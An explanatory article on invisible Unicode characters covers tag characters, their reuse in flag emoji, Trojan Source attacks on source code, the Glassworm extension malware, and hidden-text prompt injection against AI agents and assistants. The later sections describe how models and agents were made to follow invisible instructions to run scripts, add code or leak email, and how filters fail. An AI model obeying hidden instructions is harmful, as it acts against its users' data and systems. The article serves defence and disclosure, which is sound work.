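In the 1990s software developers generally agreed that programs sometimes need to know the language of a text, for example to choose a dictionary for spell checking or a pronunciation for speech. They disagreed about whether to store that information outside the text or mark it within plain text, without a markup language such as HTML.

*Language Tagging in Unicode Plain Text* (Whistler and Adams, RFC 2482, January 1999) proposed, as a compromise, 97 characters that would serve only as tags. They were copies of the 94 visible ASCII characters and the space, a character that announced a language tag (U+E0001), and one that cancelled it (U+E007F). HTML writes its tags in the same characters as the text, so a program needs a parser to tell them apart. A simple protocol could ignore the new tags by skipping every code point in their block. The tags were intended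 first for ACAP, a protocol for keeping a user's program settings on a server.

Each copy's code point is that of the ASCII character plus E0000 in hexadecimal, so the copy of j (U+006A) is U+E006A. To mark text as Japanese, whose language code is "ja", a program inserts U+E0001, U+E006A and U+E0061 before it. The language tag applies until the text ends, another language tag replaces it or the program cancels it. A program that joins two strings may need to cancel the first string's tag so that it doesn't also apply to the second.

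Whistler and Adams specified that the tags should be invisible in normal text. For debugging, they recommended showing each one as its ASCII counterpart, perhaps slightly altered. A program that did not understand tags was to leave them alone, and one that did not want them could strip them out. Their sample code for stripping tags from text stored in 32-bit units contains an error. It tests whether a code point is at least E0000 *or* at most E007F, which is true of every character, so a filter that copied it would have deleted the entire text.

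They also wrote that tag characters "can only express tag values and never textual content itself", and that they knew of no security issues. The first statement described a convention. Because the block copies ASCII, anyone can use it to spell an English sentence that software following the rules will not display.

The Consortium supported the proposal without enthusiasm. Fältström, who later supervised the IDNA tables, reviewed it for the IETF, and the IETF's *Document Action* reports that Unicode implementers reached consensus on their mailing list after some controversy. *For v3*, a later message in the IETF's mail archive, explains that the Consortium offered the tags as an alternative to a scheme that would have put language information into byte sequences left unused by UTF-8, the usual encoding of Unicode on the internet. The Consortium deliberately placed the tags in a remote part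 of the code space, where each takes four bytes, as a hint that it did not really recommend them. The tag for Japanese as used in Japan, "ja-jp", takes six characters, or 24 bytes.

### Deprecation

The Consortium encoded the tag characters in Unicode 3.1, in 2001, but discouraged their use and reserved them for special protocols. On 23 October 2002 it opened a public review on whether to deprecate them, the first issue in its new review process. Ewell (2002) argued in *In defense of Plane 14 language tags* that the Consortium should instead make them available beyond special protocols because they were a simple and extensible mechanism. One participant pointed out in *Plane 14 Tag Deprecation Issue* that the technical committee had already agreed to limit the contexts in which people used them, so the review concerned only their formal status.

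The Unicode Consortium deprecated the whole set in Unicode 5.1, in 2008. According to its *Special Areas and Format Characters*, it did so because language tagging with these characters had proved "complicated and unnecessary". Authors who needed to mark a language were using markup.

The IETF followed two years later. In November 2010, Whistler, Adams and colleagues (2010) declared the earlier RFC "historic" in *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters* (RFC 6082). The IETF uses that label for specifications that people should no longer use. Whistler and Adams, who had written the earlier RFC, wrote this one with Klensin and two others. They called the tags "an idea whose time never quite came". Email and web protocols now stated the language of a whole message in a header, and XML and similar markup could do so for part of a text. They changed the earlier RFC's status so that developers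 would not mistake it for a suitable method. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, announced its approval in *Document Action* (2010) and reported that many people had expressed support.

In the two-sentence security section of RFC 6082, Whistler and colleagues wrote that the tags might have been "slightly risky" if a program misinterpreted them or an author wrongly expected support for them, and that deprecating them could only help. Neither RFC mentions that someone might use the tags to hide a message. Deprecation also left the characters as invisible as before, since it does not change how software displays them.

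### Flags for Scotland, England and Wales

The new use came from emoji. Since Unicode 6.0, a flag emoji has consisted of two special letter symbols that spell a country code, such as JP for Japan. The codes come from a list that includes the Isle of Man and Puerto Rico but has no separate entries for the parts of the United Kingdom or for American states, so Scotland and Texas had no flags.

The Unicode Consortium's *Representing Additional Types of Flags* (June 2015) proposed spelling the longer codes of such regions in tag characters after an ordinary white flag emoji. A reader whose software did not support the tags would still see that the writer had sent a flag, and the code would not clutter the message because the tags were invisible. The proposal recommended against using a new character in place of the white flag because users would have had to wait for the Consortium to encode it,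 whereas the tags already existed.

The Consortium lifted the deprecation in two steps.

| Version | The 95 copies of ASCII | Cancel tag, U+E007F | Language tag, U+E0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2001) | Encoded, use discouraged | Encoded, use discouraged | Encoded, use discouraged |
| 5.1 (2008) | Deprecated | Deprecated | Deprecated |
| 8.0 (2015) | Not deprecated | Deprecated | Deprecated |
| 9.0 (2016) | Not deprecated | Not deprecated | Deprecated |

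The cancel tag is no longer deprecated because the final design uses it to end each flag. U+E0001 is still deprecated because its only purpose was to announce a language tag. The Unicode Consortium's *Language Tagging and Tag Characters* still advises against using the other 96 tag characters to spell out languages, although those characters are not deprecated.

The final design also replaced the white flag with a black one. The flag of Scotland consists of seven code points:

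| Code points | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U+1F3F4 | Black flag |
| U+E0067 U+E0062 | Tags for "gb", the United Kingdom |
| U+E0073 U+E0063 U+E0074 | Tags for "sct", Scotland |
| U+E007F | End of the sequence |

A phone that supports the sequence draws it as the Scottish flag. An older phone draws only the black flag, because the six tags after it are default ignorable.

The flags of England, Scotland and Wales became part of Emoji 5.0 in 2017. Emojipedia's *Emoji Flags Approved For England, Scotland, Wales* explains that the proposal left out Northern Ireland because it has no official flag. Ewell, who had defended the old language tags, complained that the draft left the status of other regional flags unclear. Any region code on the international list makes a valid sequence, but vendors decide which flags to draw. By 2020, according to Emojipedia's *Emoji-Tag-Sequenz*, major vendors supported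 the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, and only WhatsApp also supported the Texas flag. The Unicode Consortium drafted a scheme for customising other emoji with tags, but the emoji standard still provides for tags only in flags.

Under the emoji standard, a conforming program may not support an invalid tag sequence except by showing a substitute image that indicates the fault. That image could draw a reader's attention to a message hidden behind a black flag. But that standard is optional, and a program that ignores tags can still conform to Unicode.

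### Annotations within text

*Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) quotes the Consortium's script experts as saying that Unicode has "deprecated or abandoned several such attempts" to embed metadata, including the language tags and the interlinear annotation characters (U+FFF9 to U+FFFB). The experts consider control characters generally a poor way to carry metadata because they can break searching and the shaping of letters.

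Annotations of this kind include the small phonetic spellings that Japanese publishers print beside difficult words. The first of the three characters marks the start of the word, the second separates the word from its annotation, and the third marks the end of the annotation. For instance, a program could store 東京 (Tokyo) and its reading とうきょう as one unit. The Consortium intended the characters for programs' internal use and strongly discourages them in text that people exchange, unless sender and receiver have agreed to use them. It never formally deprecated them.

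The three annotation characters are harder to remove safely than tag characters. Deleting every tag character also deletes any message hidden in them, but deleting only the annotation characters leaves the annotation running into the main text, as in 東京とうきょう. The Unicode Consortium warns that the result can be unreadable or mean the opposite of the original. It tells programs either to keep everything or to remove the annotation along with the characters that enclose it.

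### Whether removal would have been better

Withdrawing the tag characters in 2008 would probably have harmed few people, since hardly anyone used them, but it would have made the Consortium's promise never to remove characters much less useful. Every developer who stores text would have had to consider which characters the Consortium might judge unimportant next, and anyone who had used a withdrawn character would have found that their valid documents had become invalid.

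Withdrawing the tags would also have done little for security. They lie in a region of the code space where even unassigned code points are default ignorable, so a withdrawn tag would have stayed invisible. Programs would have continued to accept it, because the Unicode Consortium tells developers to accept unassigned code points, which may be characters from a newer version of Unicode.

However, people can find new uses for an invisible character that has no official purpose. For seven years the 97 tags had no approved use, few developers had any reason to think about them, and ordinary software passed them along. The Consortium took advantage of this in 2015, when it chose the tags partly because they already existed and displayed nothing. Others have done so since, including people who hide instructions in prompts for AI systems. In October 2024 Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode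 tag characters* offered readers a file that looked like a pair of empty brackets but had the blog's name between them in twelve tags. Some readers saw accented letters, but only because their computers had used the wrong encoding. In reply, Mark Liberman suggested that it would be safer for browsers to display tags as gibberish.

The promise never to remove a character would not prevent the Consortium from making tags visible, since none of the guarantees in the table above fixes the default ignorable property. The flags are the obstacle, because if all tags became visible, older phones would show a row of symbols after each Scottish flag. The use of tags in flags has also complicated filtering. Until 2015 a program could delete the whole block, as Whistler and Adams had suggested, and lose nothing that readers would miss. A program that does so now turns the flags of Scotland, England and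 Wales into plain black ones.

Never removing characters is the sounder policy. The avoidable mistake was encoding 97 invisible characters that the Consortium already advised against using. Reusing them for flags was more defensible, because a new set of invisible characters would have been worse, but three ordinary flag characters would have met nearly all the demand that vendors have since served. Developers can still filter tags by context, keeping those that follow a black flag, spell a recognised code and end with the cancel tag, and deleting or displaying all others. A filter that recognised only the three recommended codes would break the Texan flag on WhatsApp and need an update each time the Consortium recommended another.

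## Reordered and invisible characters in source code

Programmers check one another's work by reading source code, the text from which a compiler builds a program. This assumes that the code the reviewer sees matches the code the compiler processes. On 1 November 2021, *Trojan Source*, by the Cambridge researchers Boucher and Anderson, showed that an attacker can break that assumption in most modern programming languages with invisible bidirectional controls. It also showed that an attacker can do this with lookalike letters.

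### One file, two programs

A compiler processes characters in the order the file stores them, while most editors display them in the order set by the Bidirectional Algorithm. Bidirectional controls among the instructions usually cause an error, but most languages accept any character in comments, which the compiler skips, and in strings, which are quoted text that the program handles as data. A control inside a comment can change how everything after it on the same line is displayed, including real instructions.

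Random reordering would produce nonsense that a reviewer would notice. Boucher and Anderson avoided this with isolates, controls that make software move a group of characters as one block. For example, nested isolates can make a line that stores the block "abc" and then the block "def" appear as "def abc", with each block still readable. With enough nesting, an attacker can make a line of code look like a different, valid line.

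| Technique | What the reviewer sees | What the compiler processes |
|---|---|---|
| Early return | The word "return" inside a comment | An instruction to leave the function at once |
| Commenting out | A comment, then a check that the user is an administrator | One long comment that contains the check, which therefore never runs |
| Stretched string | A comparison with the word "user", then a comment | A comparison with a longer string that includes the apparent comment |

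In one Python example, a function appears to subtract 50 from a bank balance of 100, but the balance stays at 100 because the function returns before the subtraction.

"Trojan Source: Invisible Vulnerabilities" demonstrated an attack that uses bidirectional control characters to display source code in a different order from the one the computer reads. The attack worked in 12 languages, including C, Java, JavaScript, Python and SQL. Each test program looked as if it would print nothing, but it printed "You are an admin." Only the compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, had any defence. It rejected the older bidirectional controls but not the isolates, so the attack still worked. Its list of forbidden characters was incomplete, a risk the IAB had warned of when it reviewed the rules for domain names.

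The lookalike attack replaces a character instead of reordering text. Boucher and Anderson defined two functions called sayHello, one with a Latin H and one with the Cyrillic Н, so that a call that seemed to run one ran the other. This worked in 10 of the 12 languages. An attacker could use it to replace a function that scrambles passwords with a copy that also sends them to the attacker. The Rust compiler warned about the mixed scripts but still built the program. Hiding an invisible character in a function's name mostly failed, because nearly all the compilers rejected it. After publication, however, other developers found that an invisible character inside the marker that ends a comment keeps the comment open, so the lines below it never run.

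Many editors colour comments differently from instructions, which might reveal the trick. A reader of Krebs on Security (2021) opened the published samples in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) editor and commented that the colours revealed the trick in every one. Boucher and Anderson had found that the colouring varied with the editor and the attack, and they expected most developers to overlook it. An attacker can also test a sample in the tools the target uses before sending it.

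### Telling nineteen suppliers at once

Nearly every affected product had the same flaw, so Boucher and Anderson had to tell many competing suppliers without letting attackers know. They sent the first reports on 25 July 2021 under a 99-day embargo. Of the 19 companies and organisations they contacted, seven took reports through an outside platform, six through their own web forms, four by encrypted email and two only by ordinary email. All 19 confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to a fix. Others quickly dismissed the report or cited their legal policies. Eleven had programmes that pay for reports of flaws, and five of those paid an average of $2,246.

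Recipients tended to close a report immediately if it did not match a familiar kind of flaw. Reports that named the recipient's own products worked best. On 9 September the researchers brought in the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helps suppliers deal with shared flaws. It accepted the case the same day, added three more suppliers and gave everyone a private discussion board. On 18 October the researchers told the security teams of 21 operating systems through a mailing list that allows at most 14 days of secrecy, which was exactly the time left before publication. The embargo mostly held, but two recipients experimented with the technique in public before it ended.

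The researchers also wanted a CVE entry, a numbered record in a public catalogue of security flaws, because suppliers take numbered flaws more seriously. The supplier of the faulty product normally requests the number, but the researchers had to turn to MITRE, the non-profit organisation that issues numbers as a last resort. On 18 October MITRE issued two, one for reordering and one for lookalikes, and filed both against the Unicode specification instead of any compiler or editor. The entry for reordering, *CVE-2021-42574*, describes an issue in "the Bidirectional Algorithm in the Unicode Specification through 14.0".

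In the follow-up paper *Talking Trojan* (2022), Boucher and Anderson used the disclosure as a natural experiment. They compared firms with non-profit organisations, and firms that handled the report themselves with firms that outsourced it. In their summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, also titled *Talking Trojan* (2022), they warn of a "potentially dangerous misalignment of incentives" between paid reporting programmes and shared platforms. A paid programme involves one researcher and one company, but a flaw in everybody's products can be fixed well only if the companies talk to each other. Many open-source projects had no confidential way to receive a report. Companies that sell Linux systems partly filled the gap, since they had the money and the motive to get shared tools repaired before publication.

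### Compilers, editors and code repositories

The suppliers that acted did so at different points between the writing of a program and its use.

| Layer | Product | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Rust 1.56.1 | Stops with an error if a comment or string contains a bidirectional control typed directly into it |
| Compiler | GCC | Warns by default, under the name -Wbidi-chars, about controls left open, but still builds the program |
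| Compiler | Clang, from the LLVM project | No warning, to keep the compiler fast; a check in clang-tidy, a separate tool |
| Language | Java | None, because its team considered the problem one for editors |
| Editor | VS Code | Marks bidirectional controls and possible lookalikes by default |
| Editor | Emacs | Highlights controls in suspicious arrangements |
| Repository | GitHub | Shows a warning banner and the code points of the controls |
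| Repository | Bitbucket | Shows the code points of the controls |
| Repository | GitLab | Marks the controls and possible lookalikes |

Boucher and Anderson proposed two remedies. The simpler one bans text-direction controls from source code and lets programmers write them as visible escape codes when a program has to print one. The other bans only controls left open, because a control that ends within its own comment or string cannot affect the code outside it. Rust chose the first and GCC the second. Rust's rule is easier to apply, but it also rejects Hebrew comments that use the controls correctly.

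To learn how often such warnings would appear, Boucher and Anderson asked GitHub to search for comments and strings with unclosed text-direction controls in the changes to public code it received between January and mid-October 2021. GitHub found 7,444 such changes among more than a billion, or about seven in a million, and 98.8% of these were harmless. Some came from malformed strings in right-to-left languages, and the researchers suspected that programming tools had inserted most of the others. The remaining 1.2% included a test file for a security scanner, deliberately obscured JavaScript and programs for disguising file names. The Rust project searched every package ever submitted to its public collection and found no attack.

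The warning would be wrong 98.8% of the time, but at a rate of seven in a million, most programmers would never see it. The few who did would mostly be writing in right-to-left languages or using faulty tools. The search did not look for lookalike names, so it could not show how common they were.

### Whether Unicode was at fault

Security Boulevard's *‘Trojan Source’ Makes Scary Headlines* (2021) called the research overblown and blamed code editors, not compilers. The Java team shared that view, and there is a good argument for it. The compiler follows the stored text correctly, and only the display is misleading. Other programs generate much of the code that compilers process, and nobody reads it, so checking it for visual tricks wastes time. Boucher and Anderson conceded that the attack is strictly a matter for the language, but they still wanted compilers to protect against it by default,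 because one change to a compiler protects people whatever editor they use. C compilers already warn about the unsafe function gets, although the fault lies with whoever calls it.

The complaint that the attack was old had some basis. A developer had described something like the stretched string in an issue filed with the Go language project, which made no change. One practitioner quoted in SecurityWeek thought the main contribution was showing how widespread the problem was. In *Trojan Source Attacks*, a reply on a security mailing list, Perry argued that people get hurt by dangers that "everyone" supposedly knows about, and that whoever writes them down and warns the public deserves full credit.

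The Unicode specification is less at fault than the CVE entries suggest. Boucher and Anderson got the same results with a Chinese and an Israeli text standard, so any encoding that supports both writing directions is likely to permit the attack. The Bidirectional Algorithm also lets programs use the structure of a text to decide its display order, an option not used by editors that displayed code like ordinary prose. But the Consortium had no standard for using that option with code, and filing the entries against Unicode raised the question with the one body whose answer could apply to every language.

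### The Consortium's standard for source code

The Unicode Consortium set up a group on source code in 2021. Mark Davis chaired it, and its members included specialists in compilers and editors. In *Seeking comments on a newly proposed Unicode TS*, Honermann (2022), a member of the group, asked the C++ committee's Unicode group to review the first draft. The draft became Unicode Technical Standard #55, which the Consortium decided to publish after a second public review closed in July 2023. Version 2, *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Unicode Consortium, 2024), edited by Robin Leroy and Davis, has separate advice for language designers, editor developers and developers of code-checking tools.

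The Consortium rejects a ban on directional controls because code can mislead even when it contains none. In one example, an Ada loop seems to run through the Hebrew alphabet from the first letter, alef, to the last, tav. The file stores tav first, but the ordinary right-to-left order of Hebrew reverses the two on screen. The range from tav to alef is empty, so the loop does nothing.

A ban can also miss characters. Boucher and Anderson's table of nine relevant controls does not include the right-to-left mark, a weaker invisible character that acts like a single right-to-left letter. The Unicode Consortium shows a line of Rust in which two of these marks make code that multiplies a number by 256 look as if it divides by 256.

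Its main remedy is for editors to display code according to its grammar. An editor divides each line into units, such as a name, a number or the contents of a string, displays the units in a fixed order, and applies the Bidirectional Algorithm only within each one. A control character in a comment can scramble the comment but cannot move the instructions next to it. This also helps honest programmers, because translating an error message and a variable name into Hebrew can otherwise split the message in two and swap the items that follow it. VS Code has used nearly the same method since version 1.66.

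Code also appears in emails, terminal windows and lists of changes, where software treats it as plain text. For these cases, the Unicode Consortium specifies a conversion that removes stray directional marks, inserts left-to-right marks where the display needs them, and closes any controls left open in comments. The conversion reports an error if it cannot correct a line. A project can require contributors to run it before accepting their code. The conversion works only if the language allows invisible marks between its words and symbols, so the Consortium asks language designers to permit them.

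Unicode also has several characters that end a line, and some editors start a new line at characters that a compiler does not treat as line breaks. If a programmer ends a comment with U+2028, a safety check after it may appear on its own line in the editor, while a C compiler treats the check as part of the comment. The Unicode Consortium recommends that languages and editors recognise the same line breaks, or that languages reject those they do not recognise.

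To catch lookalikes, the Unicode Consortium advises warning when two different names in the same program have the same skeleton. Its example is a C program that seems to set every number in a table to zero but changes only the diagonal, because one of its counters is a Cyrillic і and the other a Latin i. Such mix-ups also happen by accident, as when a Russian programmer types the first letter before switching keyboards. Banning names that mix scripts would be wrong, since a Russian programmer might well call something HTTPЗапрос ("HTTP request"). The Consortium therefore divides a name where capitals or punctuation mark a new word, and tests each part separately.

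| Part of a name | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP and Запрос, tested separately | No warning | Each part uses one script |
| Δt | No warning | Greek and Latin, but neither letter resembles one in the other script |
| Строкa with a Latin a | Warning | It looks like the all-Cyrillic word for "string" |

The Unicode Consortium advises against marking every character that resembles an ASCII one, which is close to what VS Code began doing in 2021. Russian or Greek programmers would get so many false alarms that they would turn the feature off, even though people who switch keyboards all day are the most likely to type a lookalike by accident. Compilers may issue warnings, but the Consortium does not want languages to treat deceptive-looking code as invalid, because code that only machines read would then have to follow the same rules.

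The standard also covers invisible characters. The Consortium recommends that editors offer an option to reveal every default ignorable character while keeping its effect on the text. Each joiner would appear as a small mark, and any character with a variation selector would have an outline. Persian names that need a non-joiner should not trigger a warning. As with the standard on confusables, a developer may claim conformance to only one part.

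### Glassworm

In October 2025 attackers used invisible characters, without any reordering, to hide code in extensions, the add-ons that programmers install in VS Code. Koi Security, which named the attack Glassworm, reported that it stole passwords and access tokens for code repositories, targeted 49 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and gave the attackers remote control of the programmer's machine. It then used the stolen accounts to publish infected versions of other people's extensions, which is why Koi called it a worm.

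Glassworm began on 17 October with seven extensions in Open VSX, an open-source alternative to Microsoft's extension marketplace, according to iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions*. Koi's list grew to thirteen extensions in Open VSX and one in Microsoft's marketplace. Estimates of the malware's reach range from 10,700 downloads, reported by iTnews, to more than 35,800 installations, reported in Snyk's *Defending Against Glassworm*, though neither figure is a count of victims.

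Trojan Source changes how visible code appears, whereas Glassworm stored a program in invisible characters. Endor Labs analyzed the extensions and found the program encoded in long runs of variation selectors or private-use characters, which are code points that Unicode leaves for private agreements and that often display as blanks. Koi's description of the malicious code as literally invisible is not quite right, because a JavaScript interpreter cannot run a string of variation selectors. The extension also needed visible code to decode the characters and run the result. A reviewer could have found this code, but would have had to ask why it was processing what looked like an empty string.

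Glassworm got past several defences for different reasons. Reviewers saw blank lines, and Briefly's *Self-propagating worm found in marketplaces for Visual Studio Code extensions* quotes Koi as saying that the hidden part "looks like nothing at all" to tools that scan code for suspicious instructions. The warnings that Rust, GCC and GitHub introduced after Trojan Source look for bidirectional controls, which Glassworm did not need. The Consortium had listed VS Code in 2024 as an editor that outlines variation selectors, but that helps only people who open the code, and most people install an extension without reading it. Open VSX announced security scans at publication only after the attack, according to Techzine. Koi's system caught the worm because an extension called CodeJoy behaved abnormally.

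Open VSX declared the incident closed on 21 October, but on 6 November Koi Security (2025) found three more infected extensions, with about 10,000 downloads in total. The attackers' servers were still running. Koi obtained a partial list of victims through an opening the attackers had left on one server. The list included dozens of developers and organisations and a government body in the Middle East. By then another firm, Aikido Security, had found the same hidden code in GitHub repositories. The attackers had placed it among plausible changes, apparently written by AI to suit each project.

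Reports differ on which characters the worm used, and that affects which filter would stop it. An editor that follows the Consortium's advice can reveal variation selectors because they are default ignorable, but an option based on that property would miss private-use characters, which lack it. A repository could refuse long runs of variation selectors with little disruption, because ordinary text doesn't need hundreds in a row. Private-use characters are harder to refuse, since some fonts use them for icons.

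MITRE also runs ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams use to plan their defences. On 22 April 2026 it added an entry on invisible Unicode, *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), which records one example, Glassworm. MITRE states that preventive controls cannot easily stop the method because it abuses normal system features. That is too pessimistic for source code, where a repository or compiler can reject characters that no program needs, but it is fair for files in general. MITRE instead advises defenders to look for scripts with few visible characters that decode something when they run and then start other programs or connect to the network. The entry also mentions emails and documents in which attackers use the same characters to hide instructions for AI systems.

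## Hidden text in the input of language models

Glassworm's hidden program could not run until visible code decoded it. Some language models can read a sentence spelled in invisible tag characters without any such code, and act on it as if the user had typed it.

### How a character without a glyph reaches the model

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The model computes its reply from that sequence of numbers. Fonts play no part in this, so an invisible character still becomes one or more tokens unless a program removes it first.

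Early tokenizers replaced characters missing from their lists with a placeholder. Most current ones can represent any code point because they can fall back on the individual bytes that encode it, but the model still has to learn what the tokens mean. In January 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger suggested on his blog, Embrace The Red, that tag characters had occurred in training data (*ASCII Smuggler Tool*). Because the tag block repeats ASCII in order, the regular match between a tag and its letter is probably easier to learn. According to the manual for garak, a tool that tests language models for weaknesses, some models decode such text readily and others do not (*Ascii Smuggling*).

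Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow instructions its user or operator did not give. It works because the operator's instructions, the user's question and any attached document all reach the model in one sequence of tokens. Companies train their models to give the operator and the user priority, but a model can still misjudge which words came from whom. An attacker without access to the conversation can put the text in a web page or an email that the model will read later.

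### Text that a person has already approved

Many AI products rely on a person to catch hidden text, either by reading a document before giving it to the model or by approving what the model does with it. A person reading the document won't see invisible characters. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise an ordinary-looking email that contains a hidden instruction to delete the inbox.

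Rehberger showed the same problem with skills, files of instructions that an AI agent loads when a task needs them. He took a skill on secure programming from OpenAI's collection and added an invisible passage. With command approval switched off, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, then downloaded and ran a script from the internet. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* points out that a cautious user could have read the whole file beforehand and found nothing wrong.

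Checking what an agent is about to do works better than checking what it has read. Rehberger also planted hidden text in a task description for Jules, Google's coding agent. The visible instruction was to add a harmless comment, and the hidden one was to add an extra function. Jules added the function, compiled the program and ran it. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, the function appeared in the plan Jules drew up first, but Jules had approved the plan automatically.

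### From wrong answers to obeyed instructions

Academic work on invisible characters and language software began with attacks that made machines misread text. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and two colleagues (2021) altered the input of translation systems, toxicity detectors and search engines without changing what a person would see. They used invisible characters, lookalikes, reordering and characters that erase their neighbours on screen. Boucher and Anderson, another of the four, published *Trojan Source* later that year. The four presented *Bad Characters* at an IEEE security conference in 2022, and its title contains 1,000 invisible characters.

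Boucher and colleagues found that a single hidden change to the text could noticeably worsen a vulnerable model's results, and that three were enough to break most models. A toxicity detector that had rated an insult 96.8% toxic rated the altered version 8.2%. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but with 250 invisible joiners in the phrase it returned none. These changes affected services from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM. Boucher and colleagues called for developers to clean text before a model processes it, as they would in any other application. One defence they examined was to draw the text as an image and read it back with character recognition, so that the model receives only what a person would see.

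These attacks hid content from machines or confused them. Chat models could also follow instructions in their input. Cisco's *Understanding and mitigating Unicode tag prompt injection* reports that the researcher Riley Goodside published an example on 11 January 2024. He pasted a passage containing tag characters into ChatGPT, which followed the invisible instruction and created a picture, although the visible text contained no request for it.

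### What the vendors did

Rehberger had told all the major model vendors by August 2025, most of them more than sixteen months earlier. They responded very differently.

| Product | Report | Response | Where the change took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and OpenAI's models | Goodside's public example, January 2024 | OpenAI removes tag characters | Model or programming interface |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 17 January 2024 | Closed as low severity the next day; the attack had stopped working by July | Undisclosed, but Copilot no longer displayed the links |
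| Google's Gemini models | 22 February 2024 | Accepted as a valid bug, but no mitigation by August 2025 | Nowhere |
| Google's Jules | 26 May 2025 | No mitigation by 15 August 2025 | Nowhere |
| Sourcegraph's Amp, a coding agent | 14 June 2025 | Fixed quickly | Application cleans its input |
| Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent | 5 July 2025 | Closed as resolved on 8 August | Application asks the user to confirm commands |
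| Anthropic's Claude models | Before August 2025 | Left to developers; Claude Code refused hidden text by 10 February 2026 | Claude Code |

Microsoft changed its mind after Rehberger sent a second report, with a complete attack, on 10 February 2024. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes how instructions in an email made Copilot search the user's other messages and write what it found, in invisible characters, into a link. Clicking the link would have sent the contents to the attacker. Microsoft opened a case three days after the report and asked in April for time until the end of May. It never explained its fix. Because the attack depended on the model writing hidden text as well as reading it, Rehberger advises developers to filter a model's replies as well as its input.

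A filter in the model or its programming interface (API) protects every application that uses the model. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that only OpenAI had added one. Anthropic did not intend to, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, so each company that built on Claude had to find and close the gap itself. Amazon Q, which used Claude, had been downloaded over a million times. Boucher and Anderson had wanted compilers to guard against Trojan Source to avoid such gaps.

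Amazon chose to require confirmation before its agent runs certain commands. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin of 7 October, explains that the agent could previously run these commands without asking, and that invisible characters could disguise them. The agent has asked first since a release on 17 July. Confirmation also helps against visible prompt injection, because it applies to the command regardless of where the instruction came from.

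Reports conflict about whether Claude is protected against hidden text. BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability* summarises 2025 tests by the security company FireTail and lists Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot among the assistants that remove tag characters, and Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek among those that do not. But Rehberger's attacks on applications that use Claude worked that same year. The most likely explanation is that the protection depended on how the text reached the model. In February 2026, for example, Claude Code detected hidden text in a skill while Anthropic's website, claude.ai, did not. Customers therefore learn little from a company's claim that its model is safe unless the company also names the interface.

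### Google's refusal

FireTail reported to Google on 18 September 2025 that Gemini read hidden text in its input. In one test, a researcher sent a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting", and Gemini read the title to the recipient as "Meeting. It is optional." According to vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the hidden text could also replace the organiser's name and the meeting link, and Gemini processed it before the recipient had accepted the invitation.

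Google declined to treat this as a security flaw. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving people) and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". Android Authority, in *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025), and TechRadar, in *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, both took this to mean that users were responsible. FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, advised companies to switch off Gemini's automatic access to email and calendars until Google changed its position.

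Google's argument has some merit, since a false meeting link can deceive someone without any invisible characters. But people can learn to distrust a suspicious invitation only if they can see what is suspicious about it, and here the calendar showed them nothing unusual. The argument also fails for agents, because nobody had to be deceived for Jules to run the extra function. Google's own *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists calendar invitations among the places where attackers put instructions for AI systems, and describes several layers of defence against such attacks.

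### Amazon's advice on filtering

AWS recommends that developers delete all characters in the Unicode tag block before text reaches the model, but warns that a common Java program for doing this can fail. Java stores text in UTF-16, which represents each tag character as a pair of code units called surrogates. An attacker can place one tag character between the two surrogates of another. The program deletes the complete character in the middle but leaves the unmatched surrogates on either side. These are now next to each other and form a new tag character, which the program never checks.

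AWS's Java filter repeats its deletion of hidden characters until the text stops changing, because deleting a character can join the unmatched surrogates on either side of it into a new one. The filter also deletes unmatched surrogates, which would be enough by itself, since complete characters cannot combine into new ones. One pass is enough in Python, which does not store text as surrogates. RFC 9839 warns of this kind of risk in silent deletion. A service that rejected any input containing unmatched surrogates would avoid the problem.

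The published Java code shortens each code point to sixteen bits before testing whether it is a surrogate, so it also wrongly deletes complete characters whose last sixteen bits match a surrogate's. These include symbols of Sutton SignWriting, a script for sign languages, and some rare Chinese characters. Like the faulty sample in the original RFC for language tags, the code would damage text unrelated to tags.

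Filtering the block also strips the tags from flag emoji, so a model asked about a Welsh flag would receive only a plain black one. AWS considers this a small loss that does not affect most business uses. A filter that kept valid flag sequences would avoid the loss, but AWS does not offer one. Two papers from 2026, including Graves's study described below, call the whole block deprecated, although only one of its characters still is. A developer who relied on them might not expect the filter to damage legitimate text.

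AWS's Bedrock service can block messages that contain tag characters instead of removing them. AWS advises customers to test for false alarms first, since the rule might reject a message just for containing a Scottish flag emoji. It also advises them to keep their other defences against prompt injection.

### How often models obey

In January 2025, the security company Trend Micro published a test of garak's version of Goodside's attack on seven models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the hidden text in 87.5% of attempts, its updated version in 56.25%, and Claude 3 Opus in 12.5%. The two models from the French company Mistral had the lowest rates, at 6.25% and 3.12%. All these percentages are multiples of 1/32, so the test may have used as few as 32 attempts per model, and the lowest figure may represent one success. With Trend Micro's own filter in place, no model followed the hidden text. The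 company sells the filter, but the result is unsurprising because the filter keeps the hidden text from reaching the model.

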